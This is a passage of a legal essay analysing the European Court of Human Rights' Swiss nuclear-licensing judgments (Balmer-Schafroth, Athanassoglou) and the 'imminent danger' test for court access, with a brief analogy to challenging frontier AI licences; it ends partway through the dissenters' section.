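# Balmer-Schafroth and Athanassoglou: Remote Nuclear Risk in the European Court of Human Rights and Challenges to AI Licensing

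## The Swiss plants and the right of access to a court

*Case of Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997) and *Case of Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000) are judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg ("the Court"). In both cases, people who lived near Swiss nuclear power plants wanted a judge to review the plants' operating licences, but Swiss law did not provide for this. They argued that this breached Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights ("the Convention"), which gives everyone the right to an independent court in disputes over their civil rights. The Court ruled against them by twelve votes to eight in 1997 and twelve to five in 2000. It held that Article 6 did not apply because the residents had not shown that the plants exposed them personally to a serious, specific and imminent danger.

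The Court decided only who can insist on a court hearing about a licence. It did not rule that the plants were safe, or that Switzerland had met its duty under Article 2 of the Convention to protect life. A state could win or lose a case like this whether or not its reactors were safe.

The judgments are relevant to AI because a government might require a frontier AI licence to train, use or release one of the most capable AI models. Someone who feared a catastrophe from such a model and wanted a court to examine the licence before anything went wrong would be in roughly the same position as the Swiss residents. No court has applied the two judgments to AI, so any conclusion about AI is an argument from the reasoning in nuclear cases.

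### The Convention and its institutions

The Convention is a treaty that binds the member states of the Council of Europe. People who believe that a state has violated their Convention rights can apply to the Court, normally after trying domestic remedies. The Swiss residents applied in 1993 and 1995, when applications went first to the European Commission of Human Rights ("the Commission"), which no longer exists. The Commission rejected inadmissible applications. For the rest, it established the facts and gave an opinion on whether the state had breached the Convention, as in its report on the first plant, *Balmer-Schafroth and Nine Others v. Switzerland* (1996). The Court then gave the binding judgment. Both Swiss cases went to the Grand Chamber, the Court's largest formation, which decides its most important cases.

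### How Switzerland licensed a reactor

Switzerland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1959, since replaced, required a federal licence to build or run a nuclear plant. Under section 5, the Federal Council (the Swiss government) had to refuse a licence or attach conditions where this was necessary to protect people, other people's property or important rights. An operator that met all the statutory requirements was entitled to a licence. On paper, then, the Federal Council was applying a legal test and had no general discretion to grant or refuse one.

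The operator submitted its application with a technical report and a safety analysis, and the authorities published the application and invited objections. Anyone affected by the decision who had an interest worth protecting could object. In practice, who could take part depended in large part on an emergency-planning map. The Commission described the map's zones in its admissibility decision on the second plant, *Greenpeace Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (1997). Zone 1 covered the immediate surroundings of a plant, where a serious incident might call for rapid protective measures, and zone 2 extended from there to a radius of 20 km. The Federal Council accepted that residents of zone 1 could take part in the proceedings. It turned away objectors in Austria in both cases, and objectors in Germany in the first, because they lived too far away.

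Two expert bodies, both independent of the plant operators, did the technical work. The Swiss Nuclear Safety Inspectorate (HSK, its German initials) checked the operator's safety analysis against the regulations and the international state of science and technology, then wrote a safety evaluation report. The HSK belonged administratively to the Federal Energy Office but made its technical assessments independently of that office, using only nuclear safety criteria. The Federal Nuclear Safety Commission (KSA), an advisory body, brought in expertise from outside the administration and gave the government a second opinion. After a plant was licensed, the HSK continued to supervise it, with a safety review about every ten years.

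The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, then decided as both first and last instance. Nobody could appeal its decision to a court, and the statute on the Federal Court, the country's highest court, also ruled out an appeal there. The government therefore ruled on objections to a licence that it was itself about to grant. The Commission had no doubt that the Federal Council was not a "tribunal" in the sense of Article 6.

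### Mühleberg

Bernische Kraftwerke AG, a private company, had operated the Mühleberg plant in the canton of Bern since 1971. The Federal Council at first licensed the plant for six months at a time, and by 1985 for as long as seven years. On 9 November 1990 the company applied for a licence with no end date and for permission to raise output by 10%. By the following March, the Federal Energy Office had received more than 28,000 objections. About 21,000 came from Germany and Austria, and over 99% of the total were photocopies.

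Ten of the objectors later became the applicants in Strasbourg. They owned or rented homes in the villages of Wileroltigen, Detligen and Gümmenen, inside zone 1 and four to five kilometres from the reactor. They asked the Federal Council to refuse the licence and close the plant immediately and permanently. They argued that this particular plant had serious construction defects that no repair could fix, that it fell short of current safety standards, and that its condition made an accident more likely than usual. They attached opinions from the Öko-Institut, an ecological research institute in Darmstadt, Germany, and from a specialist in Munich. They also warned in the objection that if no Swiss court could examine the licence, they would be left with a human rights application under Article 6.

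The ministry responsible for energy refused the objectors' requests to order provisional measures and gather more evidence. The Federal Council dismissed a complaint that the minister, Adolf Ogi, who was a member of the Council, was biased. On 14 December 1992 it also dismissed all the objections, allowed the 10% increase in output, and granted a licence until 31 December 2002, although the company had wanted one with no time limit. Its conditions included technical improvements, regular safety reports and limits on radioactive substances.

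The Federal Council conceded that plants of Mühleberg's age no longer met current technical standards, but said operators could maintain and modernise them well enough to run them safely. It also followed the Federal Court, which had held that only deliberate infringements of the right to life in the Swiss constitution count. Under that interpretation, running a reactor with proper precautions did not infringe the right.

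Four of the residents who had lost in Strasbourg in 1997 later applied to the Court again. By then, experts disagreed about cracks in the casing inside the reactor. A German technical inspection body, the TÜV, concluded in a 178-page opinion that the cracks threatened neither the shutdown nor the cooling of the reactor. A physicist consulted by a local association replied that the TÜV might have substantially underestimated their size. The Federal Council sided with the TÜV in October 1998 and extended the licence to the end of 2012. In *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (2001), the Court declared the new application inadmissible for the same reason as before. This third case gets less attention than the two Grand Chamber judgments, but it is useful because the application failed even though the residents could point to a known physical defect and to experts who disagreed about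 it.

### Beznau II

Beznau II is a pressurised water reactor in the canton of Aargau, five kilometres from the German border. Its operator, Nordostschweizerische Kraftwerke AG (NOK), applied for an unlimited licence on 18 December 1991. More than 18,400 objections followed, and again nearly all were photocopies. The objectors made much the same case as at Mühleberg and supported it with an Öko-Institut report of April 1992 on parts of NOK's safety analysis.

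The Federal Council took almost three years to answer. On 12 December 1994 it dismissed the objections and granted a licence until 31 December 2004, on conditions that included a programme to monitor the ageing of the plant. It addressed the objections on emergency cooling, the containment around the reactor, fire protection, emergency power, plane crashes and sabotage, and pointed to safety equipment that NOK had added since the plant opened. It also relied on a probabilistic safety analysis, a calculation of how likely an accident is, which found that a nuclear accident at Beznau II was unlikely. It considered Chernobyl irrelevant because that reactor was of a different type and had never gone through a Western-style safety review. It also noted that Swiss voters had rejected a phase-out of nuclear energy in 1990.

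Greenpeace Schweiz, seven other associations and 25 individuals applied to Strasbourg. The Commission admitted only the complaints of the twelve individuals who lived in zone 1. It rejected those of the associations and everyone outside the zone, including five people in zone 2, because they could not arguably claim that Swiss law entitled them to protection against the plant's effects. Four of the twelve later withdrew, leaving eight applicants when the Grand Chamber gave judgment.

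Those eight had seen the Mühleberg residents lose for lack of proof, and they tried to supply it with a new report by the Öko-Institut, dated November 1997, three months after the first judgment. According to the institute, the plant's back-up safety components lacked physical separation and fire protection, its emergency power supply was inadequate, and it was far more vulnerable to a plane crash than newer reactors. The institute also compared regulators and concluded that the Swiss were accepting risks that other central European countries would no longer tolerate. The Swiss Government dismissed the report as partisan and preferred the assessment of its own inspectors, who knew the plant. It could also cite an International Atomic Energy Agency team that visited in 1995 and found the plant in "very satisfactory condition". The same team recommended further safety improvements, and the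 applicants quoted its criticisms in reply.

### What neighbours could do in the civil courts

Swiss law still allowed neighbours to bring some ordinary lawsuits. Under Article 679 of the Civil Code, a person harmed or threatened by a landowner's abuse of property rights could sue for preventive measures or damages, and Article 684 prohibited harmful emissions such as smoke, noise and vibration. It is doubtful how much these provisions would have helped against a nuclear plant. Where a project in the public interest relied on powers of expropriation, neighbours could not obtain an injunction against its normal operation. They could claim compensation for the loss of their rights as neighbours only if the nuisance had been unforeseeable, affected them specially and caused substantial damage. Anyone who had moved in after 1971 would have had difficulty showing that the nuisance was unforeseeable.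 The Federal Court had also held that the authorities could examine nuclear safety only in the licensing procedure.

The Government's account of these lawsuits changed over the years. In the first Mühleberg proceedings, the Government admitted that residents who relied only on health hazards could not have sued on these grounds, as the Commission recorded in *Balmer-Schafroth and Nine Others v. Switzerland* (1995). Later in the same case, it did not rule out such an action but called it exceptional. By the time of Beznau II, it was arguing that a civil court could order the plant to close if the conditions were met, even though the licence would stand.

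The Commission was not persuaded in 1996, finding that no civil court could have reviewed the whole question of whether Mühleberg should have its licence. Some members disagreed because they thought a court would have had to examine health hazards to decide on compensation. The Court never settled the point. In the Beznau II judgment, it called the question hypothetical because the residents had not shown the kind of danger that would have made the adequacy of those civil suits matter.

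### When Article 6 gives a right to a court

Article 6 gives people access to a court when there is a dispute over a civil right that domestic law already recognises. It does not create civil rights itself. The European Court of Human Rights sets out three conditions in its guide to the Article, and they have barely changed since the 1990s. First, the applicant must have a civil right that domestic law at least arguably recognises. Second, there must be a genuine and serious dispute over whether that right exists, its scope or how a person may exercise it. Third, the outcome of the proceedings must be directly decisive for the right. An applicant who fails any of these conditions has no claim under Article 6, however unfair the procedure was.

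The Swiss residents showed fairly easily that a right was at stake. The Government argued that physical integrity was not a "civil" right, since nobody was claiming money. The Commission had avoided this objection by treating the case as one about the residents' use of their property. In 1997 the Court instead described the right as one to adequate protection of physical integrity from the risks of nuclear energy, and found it in section 5 of the Nuclear Energy Act and in the constitutional right to life.

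On whether a dispute existed, the Government contended that the licence raised technical and political questions which courts could not properly review. The Court disagreed because the complex technical data served only to let the Federal Council check whether the operator had met the legal conditions, which made the decision "more akin to a judicial act than to a general policy decision". The Federal Council had also accepted the residents' objections as admissible, which made it hard to say that no serious dispute existed. By the time of Beznau II the Government no longer contested any of this. In 1997 the Court had also unanimously rejected another Government objection, holding that the residents were "victims", people directly affected by the measure they complained of, because the Federal Council had let them object.

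The remaining requirement was that the outcome of the proceedings be directly decisive for the right, since a loose connection is not enough. The Court's guide gives the example of disciplinary proceedings against a member of a profession, which are not decisive for the person's right to go on practising if they cannot themselves affect it. In the nuclear cases, the Court held that the licensing decision would be closely enough linked to the residents' physical safety only if they personally faced a danger that was serious, specific and, above all, imminent. The residents failed this danger test, so the right to a court did not apply. The guide still cites the two judgments as its example of a link that is "too tenuous and remote".

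### Access to a court and the right to life

The Mühleberg applicants wanted the Court to find a violation and give Switzerland the chance to reopen the proceedings. If they had won, the residents would have got a hearing before an independent tribunal, which might have read the same expert reports and upheld the licence.

The residents in both cases raised the right to life indirectly. They did not ask the Court to find that Switzerland had violated Article 2. They relied on Article 13, which guarantees an effective remedy to people with an arguable complaint under the Convention, and said that they had no way of complaining in Switzerland about threats to their life and physical integrity. In 1997 the Court dealt with this complaint in one sentence, by applying its conclusion on Article 6. In 2000 it held that the residents had no arguable claim under Article 2 "in relation to the Federal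 Council's decision as such", again because the link between the licence and their safety was remote. The words "as such" limited this holding to the decision itself, and the Court declined to consider what would follow if the running of the plant gave rise to an arguable claim.

In the Beznau II judgment, the Court reviewed the inspectors' reports and the international missions, and remarked that the later ones tended to confirm the expertise behind the licence. But it used them to decide whether the residents had shown that they were personally in danger. It said explicitly that its task was to decide whether their arguments were tenable, and that it did not have to decide whether they were right under Swiss law.

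The danger test is also easy to confuse with the "real and immediate risk" test under Article 2, which protects the right to life. That test comes from *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), a case about protecting people from criminals, as the Court explains in its *Guide on Article 2 of the Convention* (2025). Authorities breach Article 2 if they knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life from someone else's crime and failed to take the steps reasonably expected of them. Under this test, the risk obliges the state to act, and the court decides whether the state did enough. The danger test applies earlier, to decide whether a resident can get a hearing at all. The wording can overlap because the Court sometimes also requires a "real and imminent" risk before applying Article 2, for instance to people who survived an accident. But a resident's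 failure to meet the danger test under Article 6 does not show that the state has done its duty under Article 2. For dangerous industries, that duty includes proper rules on licensing and supervision, and it begins well before an accident is imminent.

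## The majority's case for requiring an imminent personal danger

The danger test comes from one paragraph (§ 40) of the 1997 Mühleberg judgment. By that point the Court had agreed with the residents about nearly everything else, so the outcome depended entirely on this paragraph. The Court quoted it in the 2000 Beznau II judgment and added arguments about expert evidence and democracy.

### What the Mühleberg residents won first

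Switzerland first argued that the ten residents were not victims, because the consequences of the alleged violations were too remote to affect them directly and personally. The European Court of Human Rights rejected this argument because the Federal Council had accepted the residents' objections for examination, and the residents wanted to put the same objections before a tribunal (§§ 24-26). A person can be a victim without having suffered harm, because harm matters only when the Court considers compensation.

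This seems inconsistent with § 40, where most of the same judges found the link between the licence and the residents too remote. The two findings probably concern different questions. The residents complained that no court would hear them. If Article 6 entitled them to a court, Switzerland had already violated it in December 1992, when the Federal Council dismissed their objections, whether or not an accident followed. The risk of an accident mattered only to whether Article 6 gave them that entitlement.

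The Court then considered whether Article 6 applied. It found a right in Swiss law to adequate protection from nuclear risks, although the residents had never claimed any loss or asked for compensation (§§ 33-34). The Government objected more strongly on whether there was a dispute that courts could decide. It argued that the question was highly technical and that, even if judges had the knowledge and the time, the moral and political responsibility lay with the political authorities. It added that democratic debate would become pointless if every decision affecting someone's financial interests ended up before a judge. The residents replied that judges regularly handle technical disputes, such as those over buildings or hazardous sites, and appoint an impartial expert when they need one.

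The residents won this argument too, because the Federal Council had been applying statutory conditions (§ 37). The Court contrasted that with the nuclear moratorium of 1990, which it regarded as general policy. The Swiss cases don't support barring judges from reviewing a licence simply because the subject is too technical.

### The two halves of § 40

The remaining question was whether the outcome of the licensing procedure was directly decisive for the residents' right. The Court observed that the residents had tried to prove that there were technical defects and that the danger to the population and the environment in general needed to be reduced. It found that they had not connected those defects to their own physical safety, because they had not shown that they personally faced a danger that was serious, specific "and, above all, imminent".

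The other half of the paragraph is about remedies. The Court held that without an established danger, the effects of anything the Federal Council might have ordered remained hypothetical. If the Federal Council had made the operator install a better cooling system, for example, one could not say how much safer this made a family in Wileroltigen without knowing how much danger the old system had put them in. The finding on remedies therefore follows from the finding on danger, and the Court did not look separately at whether repairs or closure would have worked. Closure, which the residents wanted, would plainly have removed the risk of an accident while running the reactor. Still, the Court said that neither the dangers nor the remedies were probable enough. On that wording, an applicant could presumably prove the danger and still lose because the decision under challenge would not reduce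 it, though neither Swiss case tested this.

The Court cited earlier judgments for the general rule that a tenuous link is not enough, but it cited none for the requirement that the danger be imminent, and it never defined "imminent". The French text, which appears in JAAC's *Athanassoglou et autres c / Suisse* (2000), part of a Swiss official series of rulings, makes "specific" a little clearer. It uses the word *précise*, which suggests a danger that one can identify, such as a known fault that leads to a known kind of failure. "Imminent" is harder to interpret because it might mean that an accident is close in time or that it is likely. Likelihood must have some role, since the Court spoke of a "degree of probability" in the same paragraph. For a reactor, the two meanings can differ greatly. A plant with a steady one in a hundred chance of a meltdown every year would be extremely dangerous,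 even though on any given day a meltdown would not be about to happen.

The Court accepted this reasoning by twelve votes to eight. The European Commission of Human Rights had found a breach of Article 6 in its 1996 report, by sixteen votes to twelve. Across the two bodies, the votes on whether Switzerland had breached the Article were split evenly, 24 to 24. The Court's judgment bound Switzerland, but it is hard to see it as settled opinion.

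### Beznau II and the weight of official expertise

The Beznau II residents accepted that their complaint was of the same kind as the Mühleberg one and tried to win on the facts, using the new Öko-Institut report on the plant's defects. Fifteen of the Commission's thirty voting members considered the report sufficient evidence of a specific and immediate danger, and the residents lost there only on the acting president's casting vote. They lost in the Grand Chamber by twelve votes to five.

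The European Court of Human Rights first asked whether the residents' arguments were "sufficiently tenable" (§ 48), a standard that sounds easy to meet. It then considered the expert reviews behind the licence and stressed that the inspectorate and the safety commission were both independent of the operator (§ 49). The residents countered these reviews with reports from one institute.

Later inspections also counted in the Government's favour (§ 50). The international team praised the plant's condition in 1995. In late 1998 a second team, of eleven experts, reviewed the inspectorate's working methods, and six of them visited Beznau II. The experts recorded good practices for other regulators to learn from, but the residents pointed out that they had also criticised a shortage of staff and a lack of guidelines, especially on fire and earthquakes. In its own annual reports, the inspectorate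 rated the plant's condition as good, and in the one for 1997 it described the incidents there as minor.

The Court conceded that these later reports had no direct bearing on the dangers at the time of the 1994 licence, but used them as confirmation. The residents also relied on later evidence. In February 2000 they told the Court that staff at British Nuclear Fuels, which supplied Beznau II, had falsified safety data for fuel between 1996 and 1998, and that the Japanese authorities had refused the fuel. The Court noted that this concerned a later period and held that it did not show an imminent danger either. That may well be right, but the Court seems to have given later evidence more weight when it was reassuring.

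The Court also applied a stricter test in § 51 than the one it set in § 48. A tenable argument is one that might succeed, but in § 51 the Court asked whether the new report *showed* a serious, specific and imminent danger, which is closer to asking for proof. One possible defence, which the Court did not quite state, is that the residents' argument about Swiss law only had to be tenable, while the link between the licence and their own safety was a condition of Article 6 that the Court had to settle for itself.

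The residents asked the Court to distinguish the right to have a court examine a licence from any right to have the plant closed (§ 38). They argued that proving a serious risk should be enough to get the examination. If they first had to prove that an accident was imminent, they said, they would in practice have to prove as much to get the examination as to get the plant closed. The Court summarised this argument but never answered it directly. It held that nothing distinguished these residents from those at Mühleberg, since neither group had claimed any loss and both had submitted expert reports.

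When Beznau II was down for maintenance in 1999, the residents asked the Court to keep it from restarting until the judgment. The Grand Chamber refused by sixteen votes to none, with one abstention.

### Nuclear power as a choice for voters

In 1997 the Court had treated the licence as the application of a statute. In 2000 it put much more emphasis on politics. In reply to questions from the Court, the residents had written that every atomic power station releases radiation in normal operation and so endangers health, and that "a decision of principle in respect of nuclear energy" was necessary (§ 52). The Court took this as a sign that they were complaining less about a specific and imminent danger to themselves than about a general danger from all nuclear plants. To that extent, it said, they wanted to use Article 6 to contest nuclear power as such, or at least to move the final decision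 on each plant from the government to the courts (§ 53).

The Court replied that each state must choose through its own democratic processes how to regulate nuclear power, which it called "a policy decision" (§ 54). Article 6 requires access to a court for people with an arguable claim of unlawful interference with their own civil rights, but it does not dictate a particular scheme of regulation. Swiss law had let the neighbours object to the licence, but otherwise gave them only the ordinary civil claims that any neighbour has. The Federal Council had therefore settled the general question of whether the plant could keep running, without determining any individual's civil right (§ 55).

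Trechsel (1996) gave a fuller version of the democratic argument in *Dissenting Opinion of Mr. S. Trechsel*. He was a member of the Commission who, with five colleagues, disagreed with its finding against Switzerland in the Mühleberg case. He admitted that, viewed narrowly, the case was hard to distinguish from earlier ones in which the Court had applied Article 6 to more ordinary permits, but he thought nuclear plants differed in scale. Although they produced a considerable part of the country's energy with relatively little ecological harm, the dangers of an accident were enormous, and Chernobyl had shown that the effects could reach hundreds or even thousands of kilometres. He did not deny that a licence might affect neighbours' civil rights, but he found it artificial to describe a decision of that size as the "determination" of those rights.

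Trechsel supported this with an analogy to war. If a government were planning military action against a neighbouring country, one could identify areas where damage to property, and even injury or death, was highly probable. He could not believe that Article 6 entitled the people living there to have a court decide whether the action was lawful. He thought energy policy likewise belonged to national politics, and that some people near any nuclear plant would always object to the result.

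The comparison with going to war has some force against the idea that anyone affected by a national decision may challenge it in court, but it fits the Swiss licence less well. An operator that met the conditions of the Nuclear Energy Act was entitled to its licence, whereas a government going to war is not checking an application against statutory conditions. The Court relied on that entitlement in 1997 and repeated the passage in 2000 (§ 45), so it cannot have fully accepted Trechsel's view. The residents lost both cases because they had not established a personal danger. The policy argument explains why the majority was comfortable with that result.

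Switzerland was about the best country in which to make the democratic argument. Any 100,000 citizens can seek a popular vote on a constitutional amendment. Voters rejected an initiative on nuclear safety in 1979 and one against further plants in 1984. In 1990 they approved a moratorium on building plants but rejected a phase-out, and two more initiatives were pending when the Court gave judgment in 2000.

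In 1998 the Federal Council extended the Mühleberg plant's licence by only ten years because the people of the canton of Bern had opposed the plant in a consultative referendum, as the European Court of Human Rights recorded in its 2001 decision on Mühleberg. Objectors therefore had some influence without going to court, but this also suggests that licensing was more political than the Court had assumed in 1997.

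### Remoteness and the right to life

These cases connect to the right to life only through § 59 of the Beznau II judgment, which concerns the right to an effective remedy under Article 13. There the Court reused its reasoning on Article 6. It found that the licensing decision was too remote from the residents' safety to give them an arguable claim against it under Article 2, or under Article 8, which they invoked to protect their physical integrity.

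Under Article 6 the Court had considered how closely the licence affected rights in Swiss law. In § 59 it applied the same answer to rights in the Convention. This is a bigger step than it looks, because the Court did not discuss what Articles 2 and 8 demand of a state that licenses a dangerous industry. A government could cite § 59 against someone who argues that granting a licence in itself violates their right to life, but not as a finding that the state had met its duties under Article 2, because the Court did not decide that question.

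### Cracks, earthquakes and a third attempt

The four Mühleberg residents who returned to Strasbourg over the 1998 licence followed the wording of the danger test in their application. They said the danger was serious because even comparatively small doses of radiation damage health, and specific because nuclear fission needs elaborate safety measures and everyone knows that accidents put health at risk. They called it imminent because an accident, and an earthquake in particular, was more likely than the authorities accepted, and because the plant lagged behind international safety standards.

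They brought two new expert opinions. A physicist listed four events at the plant: a fire in 1971, a breakdown of filters in 1986, a security lapse in 1989, when a temporary worker took photographs inside, and cracks in the casing inside the reactor since 1990. He thought the authorities' earthquake probabilities were too low and the emergency systems could not make up for all the plant's deficiencies. A medical doctor wrote that radiation might irreparably damage the neighbours' health without their feeling anything, and that even a small accident might cause additional cancers.

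By contrast, the TÜV, the German inspection body, had calculated how fast the cracks would grow and expected only an insignificant loss of safety in the coming years. It also thought the plant's monitoring could find and measure cracks before they became dangerous. In a statement attached to a letter of May 2000, the nuclear inspectorate put the probability of earthquake damage to the reactor at between 5 and 10 in a million per year, based on earthquake accidents at nuclear plants around the world. It called the probability of a plane crash on the plant negligibly small.

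The European Court of Human Rights dealt with all this briefly. Three of the seven judges had been in the 1997 majority. The Court noted that the Federal Council had relied on the TÜV and the inspectorate, that the residents' personal circumstances had not changed, and that they still claimed no loss. It found that the new opinions did not show a serious, specific and imminent danger. Its reasoning did not discuss the cracks or explain why the government's experts were more convincing, and it mentioned the earthquake figure only in its summary of the facts. One therefore cannot treat 5 to 10 in a million as a risk the Court approved, or as just short of imminence.

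The residents' case on imminence was weak. A risk can be higher than the authorities think and still be tiny, and an old plant can fall behind modern standards without being close to an accident. But the decision leaves unclear what evidence would have been enough, if a known defect and a dispute among experts were not. Where the experts disagreed, the Court in practice accepted the views of those the government had relied on.

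### Evidence of a harm that has not happened

The Commission had taken a similar approach to future harm in a case about nuclear weapons. In June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced that France would resume nuclear tests in the South Pacific. Nineteen people in French Polynesia complained that this violated several of their Convention rights, including the right to life. In December 1995, in *Tauira and Others v. France*, the Commission held that they were not victims. It said that, in principle, people can apply to Strasbourg about violations that have happened, but not to prevent potential ones. It allowed for exceptional circumstances, such as when a state is about to deport someone who faces inhuman treatment abroad. Even then, applicants need reasonable and convincing evidence that a violation will probably affect them personally. The newspaper European Voice (1995) reported that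 "mere suspicion or conjecture" was insufficient.

The Commission added that people cannot rely on the inherent risks of nuclear energy alone, whether civil or military, because many human activities involve risk. They must argue in detail that the authorities took inadequate precautions, and that damage is therefore so probable that it can count as a violation. The Polynesian applicants fell well short of this standard. They supplied no medical records, and some of them lived more than 1,000 km from the test site. Scientists disagreed about whether further tests might break up the atoll, and the Commission said that it could not judge their conflicting reports. It held that the applicants could not base their claim on such a controversial scenario.

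This reasoning has merit because an international body without inspectors or laboratories is badly placed to settle a dispute between geologists. If disagreement alone were enough, anyone able to commission a critical report could turn a possible future harm into a present violation. But the requirement also means that the applicant bears the whole burden of scientific uncertainty.

The Swiss Government used *Tauira* almost at once, asking the Commission in February 1996 to reject the Mühleberg case on the ground that the residents were not victims. The Commission refused, and the Court later rejected the same objection. The comparison with *Tauira* was poor on that point, because the Polynesians complained of threats to their lives and health, whereas the Mühleberg residents complained that they had no access to a court. Yet in § 40 the Court made a very similar requirement of probability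 a condition for applying Article 6, although it did not cite *Tauira* there.

The European Court of Human Rights itself adopted the rule on future victims in *Asselbourg and Others v. Luxembourg* (1999). 78 people and Greenpeace's Luxembourg branch wanted stricter conditions in the licence for a new electric steelworks. Most of the people said they lived within a kilometre and a half of it. Because the applicants had challenged the licence before the plant existed, the Court regarded their Article 8 complaint as an attempt to prevent a violation. It found that merely mentioning the pollution risks of steelmaking did not make them victims.

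Under Article 6 the Court cited § 40 of the Mühleberg judgment but described the requirement differently. It said the steelworks' neighbours had failed to link the licence conditions to personal damage that was, "if not probable, at least reasonably foreseeable". This test is much less demanding than imminence, and the phrase seems to come from Luxembourg's Conseil d'Etat, which had ruled against the same neighbours. The wording had little effect on the outcome, because the Conseil d'Etat had full power to review the licence, and the availability of that review was enough to defeat the complaint. Nine months later, in the Beznau II judgment, the Court again required the danger to be "above all, imminent".

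### Personal claims and claims for everyone

The most practical justification for the danger test is that the Convention does not allow an actio popularis, a claim in the general interest by someone whom the matter does not affect personally. More than 28,000 people objected to the Mühleberg licence. If sharing in a general danger were enough to give someone a right to a court, it is hard to say who would be excluded, given how far the effects of Chernobyl travelled. The Court limited that right by requiring a danger to the applicant personally.

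The Court could have chosen a different limit. In April 1997, the European Commission of Human Rights used the emergency-planning map to decide which of the Beznau II applicants could continue. It considered the outcome of the licensing dispute directly decisive for residents of zone 1 and rejected everyone else. Four months later, the Court set a limit in the Mühleberg judgment that was so strict it excluded zone 1 residents too, and no applicant in any of the three Swiss cases met it. The majority therefore has to justify more than the bar on general claims. It also has to explain why people for whom the state had planned rapid protective measures were no better placed than the general public.

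The Court still uses strict conditions for individuals to keep out general claims. Sefkow-Werner's *Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR's Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi* finds that it did so in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), a climate case against Switzerland. According to ESCR-Net's case summary, *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, individuals must now show high-intensity exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for individual protection.

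A last argument for Switzerland is that the residents could already take the personal part of their complaint to court. Schermers, Marxer and colleagues (1996) took this view in the Commission, in *Dissenting Opinion of MM. H.G. Schermers, B. Marxer*. Neighbours could sue for the lost value of their property, and a judge would have had to consider any health hazards in assessing the loss. Those who had lived there before the plant was built could say they had not foreseen the nuisance, so their claims would not have looked unreasonable. On this account, Swiss law sensibly left individual losses to judges and the plant's future to the government and the voters.

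The weakness of this argument is that the residents had not yet lost anything and wanted to prevent an accident. Schermers and colleagues conceded that the lawsuits available under Swiss law would not have allowed a judge to examine the operating licence as such. The majority of the Court did not need this argument, because on its reasoning the residents would have had no right to a court under Article 6 even if Swiss law had offered them no lawsuit.

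## The dissenters' case for letting a court judge the danger

Thirteen judges dissented in the two Swiss nuclear cases, eight in 1997 and five in 2000. None of the first eight sat in the second case. Three judges, Wildhaber, Makarczyk and Baka, voted with the majority both times. The dissenters thought a Swiss court should have decided how dangerous the plants were, and that the majority had demanded proof from the residents too early. None of them found that either plant was unsafe.

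### What a resident must prove to get a hearing

Judge Pettiti wrote the main dissent to the 1997 Mühleberg judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, and six colleagues joined it. He argued that Article 6 covers any genuine and serious dispute in which risk and damage are likely, and that applicants do not have to prove at the outset that a risk exists or what its consequences would be. The residents had never had the chance to show a court how serious the danger was. Pettiti complained that the majority had not explained why the link was too tenuous or why the residents had to show beforehand that the danger was imminent. He noted that even the Federal Council had not found the link too tenuous.

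He relied on *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), in which the Court let people complain about secret surveillance although they could not show that anyone had spied on them. *Klass* gives him only partial support, because it concerns who counts as a victim, and the Mühleberg residents had already won that point. Still, neighbours of a reactor face a similar difficulty, because they can hardly prove that an accident is coming when accidents are rare and give little warning.

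The majority could reply that Pettiti's own threshold was vague. He wanted "proof of a link and of the potential danger", but did not say how likely the damage had to be. He also pointed out that fallout from Chernobyl was still affecting western Europe in 1997. If a potential danger is enough, and the danger crosses borders, a great many people could demand a hearing, so Pettiti needed a way to distinguish the ten applicants from everyone else.

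### The iodine tablets

He found it in the residents' written pleadings, which he quoted at length. The authorities had given people in zone 1 iodine tablets in advance. Residents who took them immediately in an emergency would absorb less radioactivity while waiting to leave. People further away would get tablets only if an incident happened, because the authorities assumed there would be time to hand them out. The residents inferred that the authorities had in mind some accidents that would affect only the immediate neighbours. In a major accident, too, the neighbours would have less warning and would have to leave sooner than other people.

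The tablets were probably the residents' best evidence that the danger was personal to them. This evidence came from the state's own conduct, and a judge needs no knowledge of reactors to understand it. It also addresses the worry about an actio popularis, because only a limited number of households received tablets in advance. The majority did not mention the tablets in § 40.

If it had, it would presumably have said that planning for an accident does not mean expecting one soon. Ships, for example, carry lifeboats on every voyage. A court that treated emergency planning as an admission of danger might also discourage governments from planning. These are good answers on imminence, but neither shows that zone 1 residents faced only the same danger as the general public.

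### Where the requirement of imminence came from

In 1996 the European Commission of Human Rights found a violation in the Mühleberg case by sixteen votes to twelve, but 22 of its 28 members accepted or assumed that Article 6 covered the dispute. Six of the twelve in the minority thought that the ordinary civil courts already gave the residents a tribunal, which assumes that they were entitled to one. Only Trechsel and the five members who joined him thought that Article 6 did not apply, because in their view energy policy belongs to national politics. No opinion in the Commission's report mentions an imminent danger.

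Earlier case law also supported the dissenters. The Commission had relied on *Zander v. Sweden* (1993) when it admitted the Beznau II case, and fifteen of its members cited it again in a dissent by Liddy and Bratza, printed in the official reports of the European Court of Human Rights (2000). In *Zander*, neighbours of a refuse dump feared it would pollute their wells. The licensing board dismissed their challenge because it thought water was unlikely to pass from the dump to the wells, but still ordered regular tests of the well water. The Court held that the outcome was directly decisive for the neighbours' entitlement to protection against pollution, and did not require the pollution to be imminent. The majority did not cite *Zander* in either of the Swiss cases.

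Pettiti did cite it, along with other cases about permits and licences that he considered minor compared with the dangers of a nuclear accident. He argued that if courts can supervise quarries, motorways and waste sites, they must be able to supervise nuclear power stations. But this follows only if the size of the possible harm counts in the applicant's favour. The majority wanted the harm to be probable as well, and the neighbours of a dump may have the better claim there, since a dump is more likely to pollute a well than a reactor is to melt down. Pettiti apparently assumed that a very grave harm can make up for a low probability. The majority required a danger that was "not only serious but also specific and, above all, imminent", which suggests that it disagreed, but it gave no reason.

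In the Beznau II case, the residents claimed a danger that was *unmittelbar*, a German word that can mean "direct" as well as "immediate", and a direct danger need not be close in time. The Commission translated the word as "imminent", while the Court, describing the same claim, wrote "immediate".

### Proving that a catastrophe is near

In their joint dissent to the European Court of Human Rights' Beznau II judgment in 2000, Judges Costa, Tulkens, Fischbach, Casadevall and Maruste questioned whether anyone could meet the test, calling it "virtually impossible" to prove an imminent danger from an inherently dangerous installation. They wrote that past catastrophes were "obviously unforeseeable or, in any event, unforeseen".

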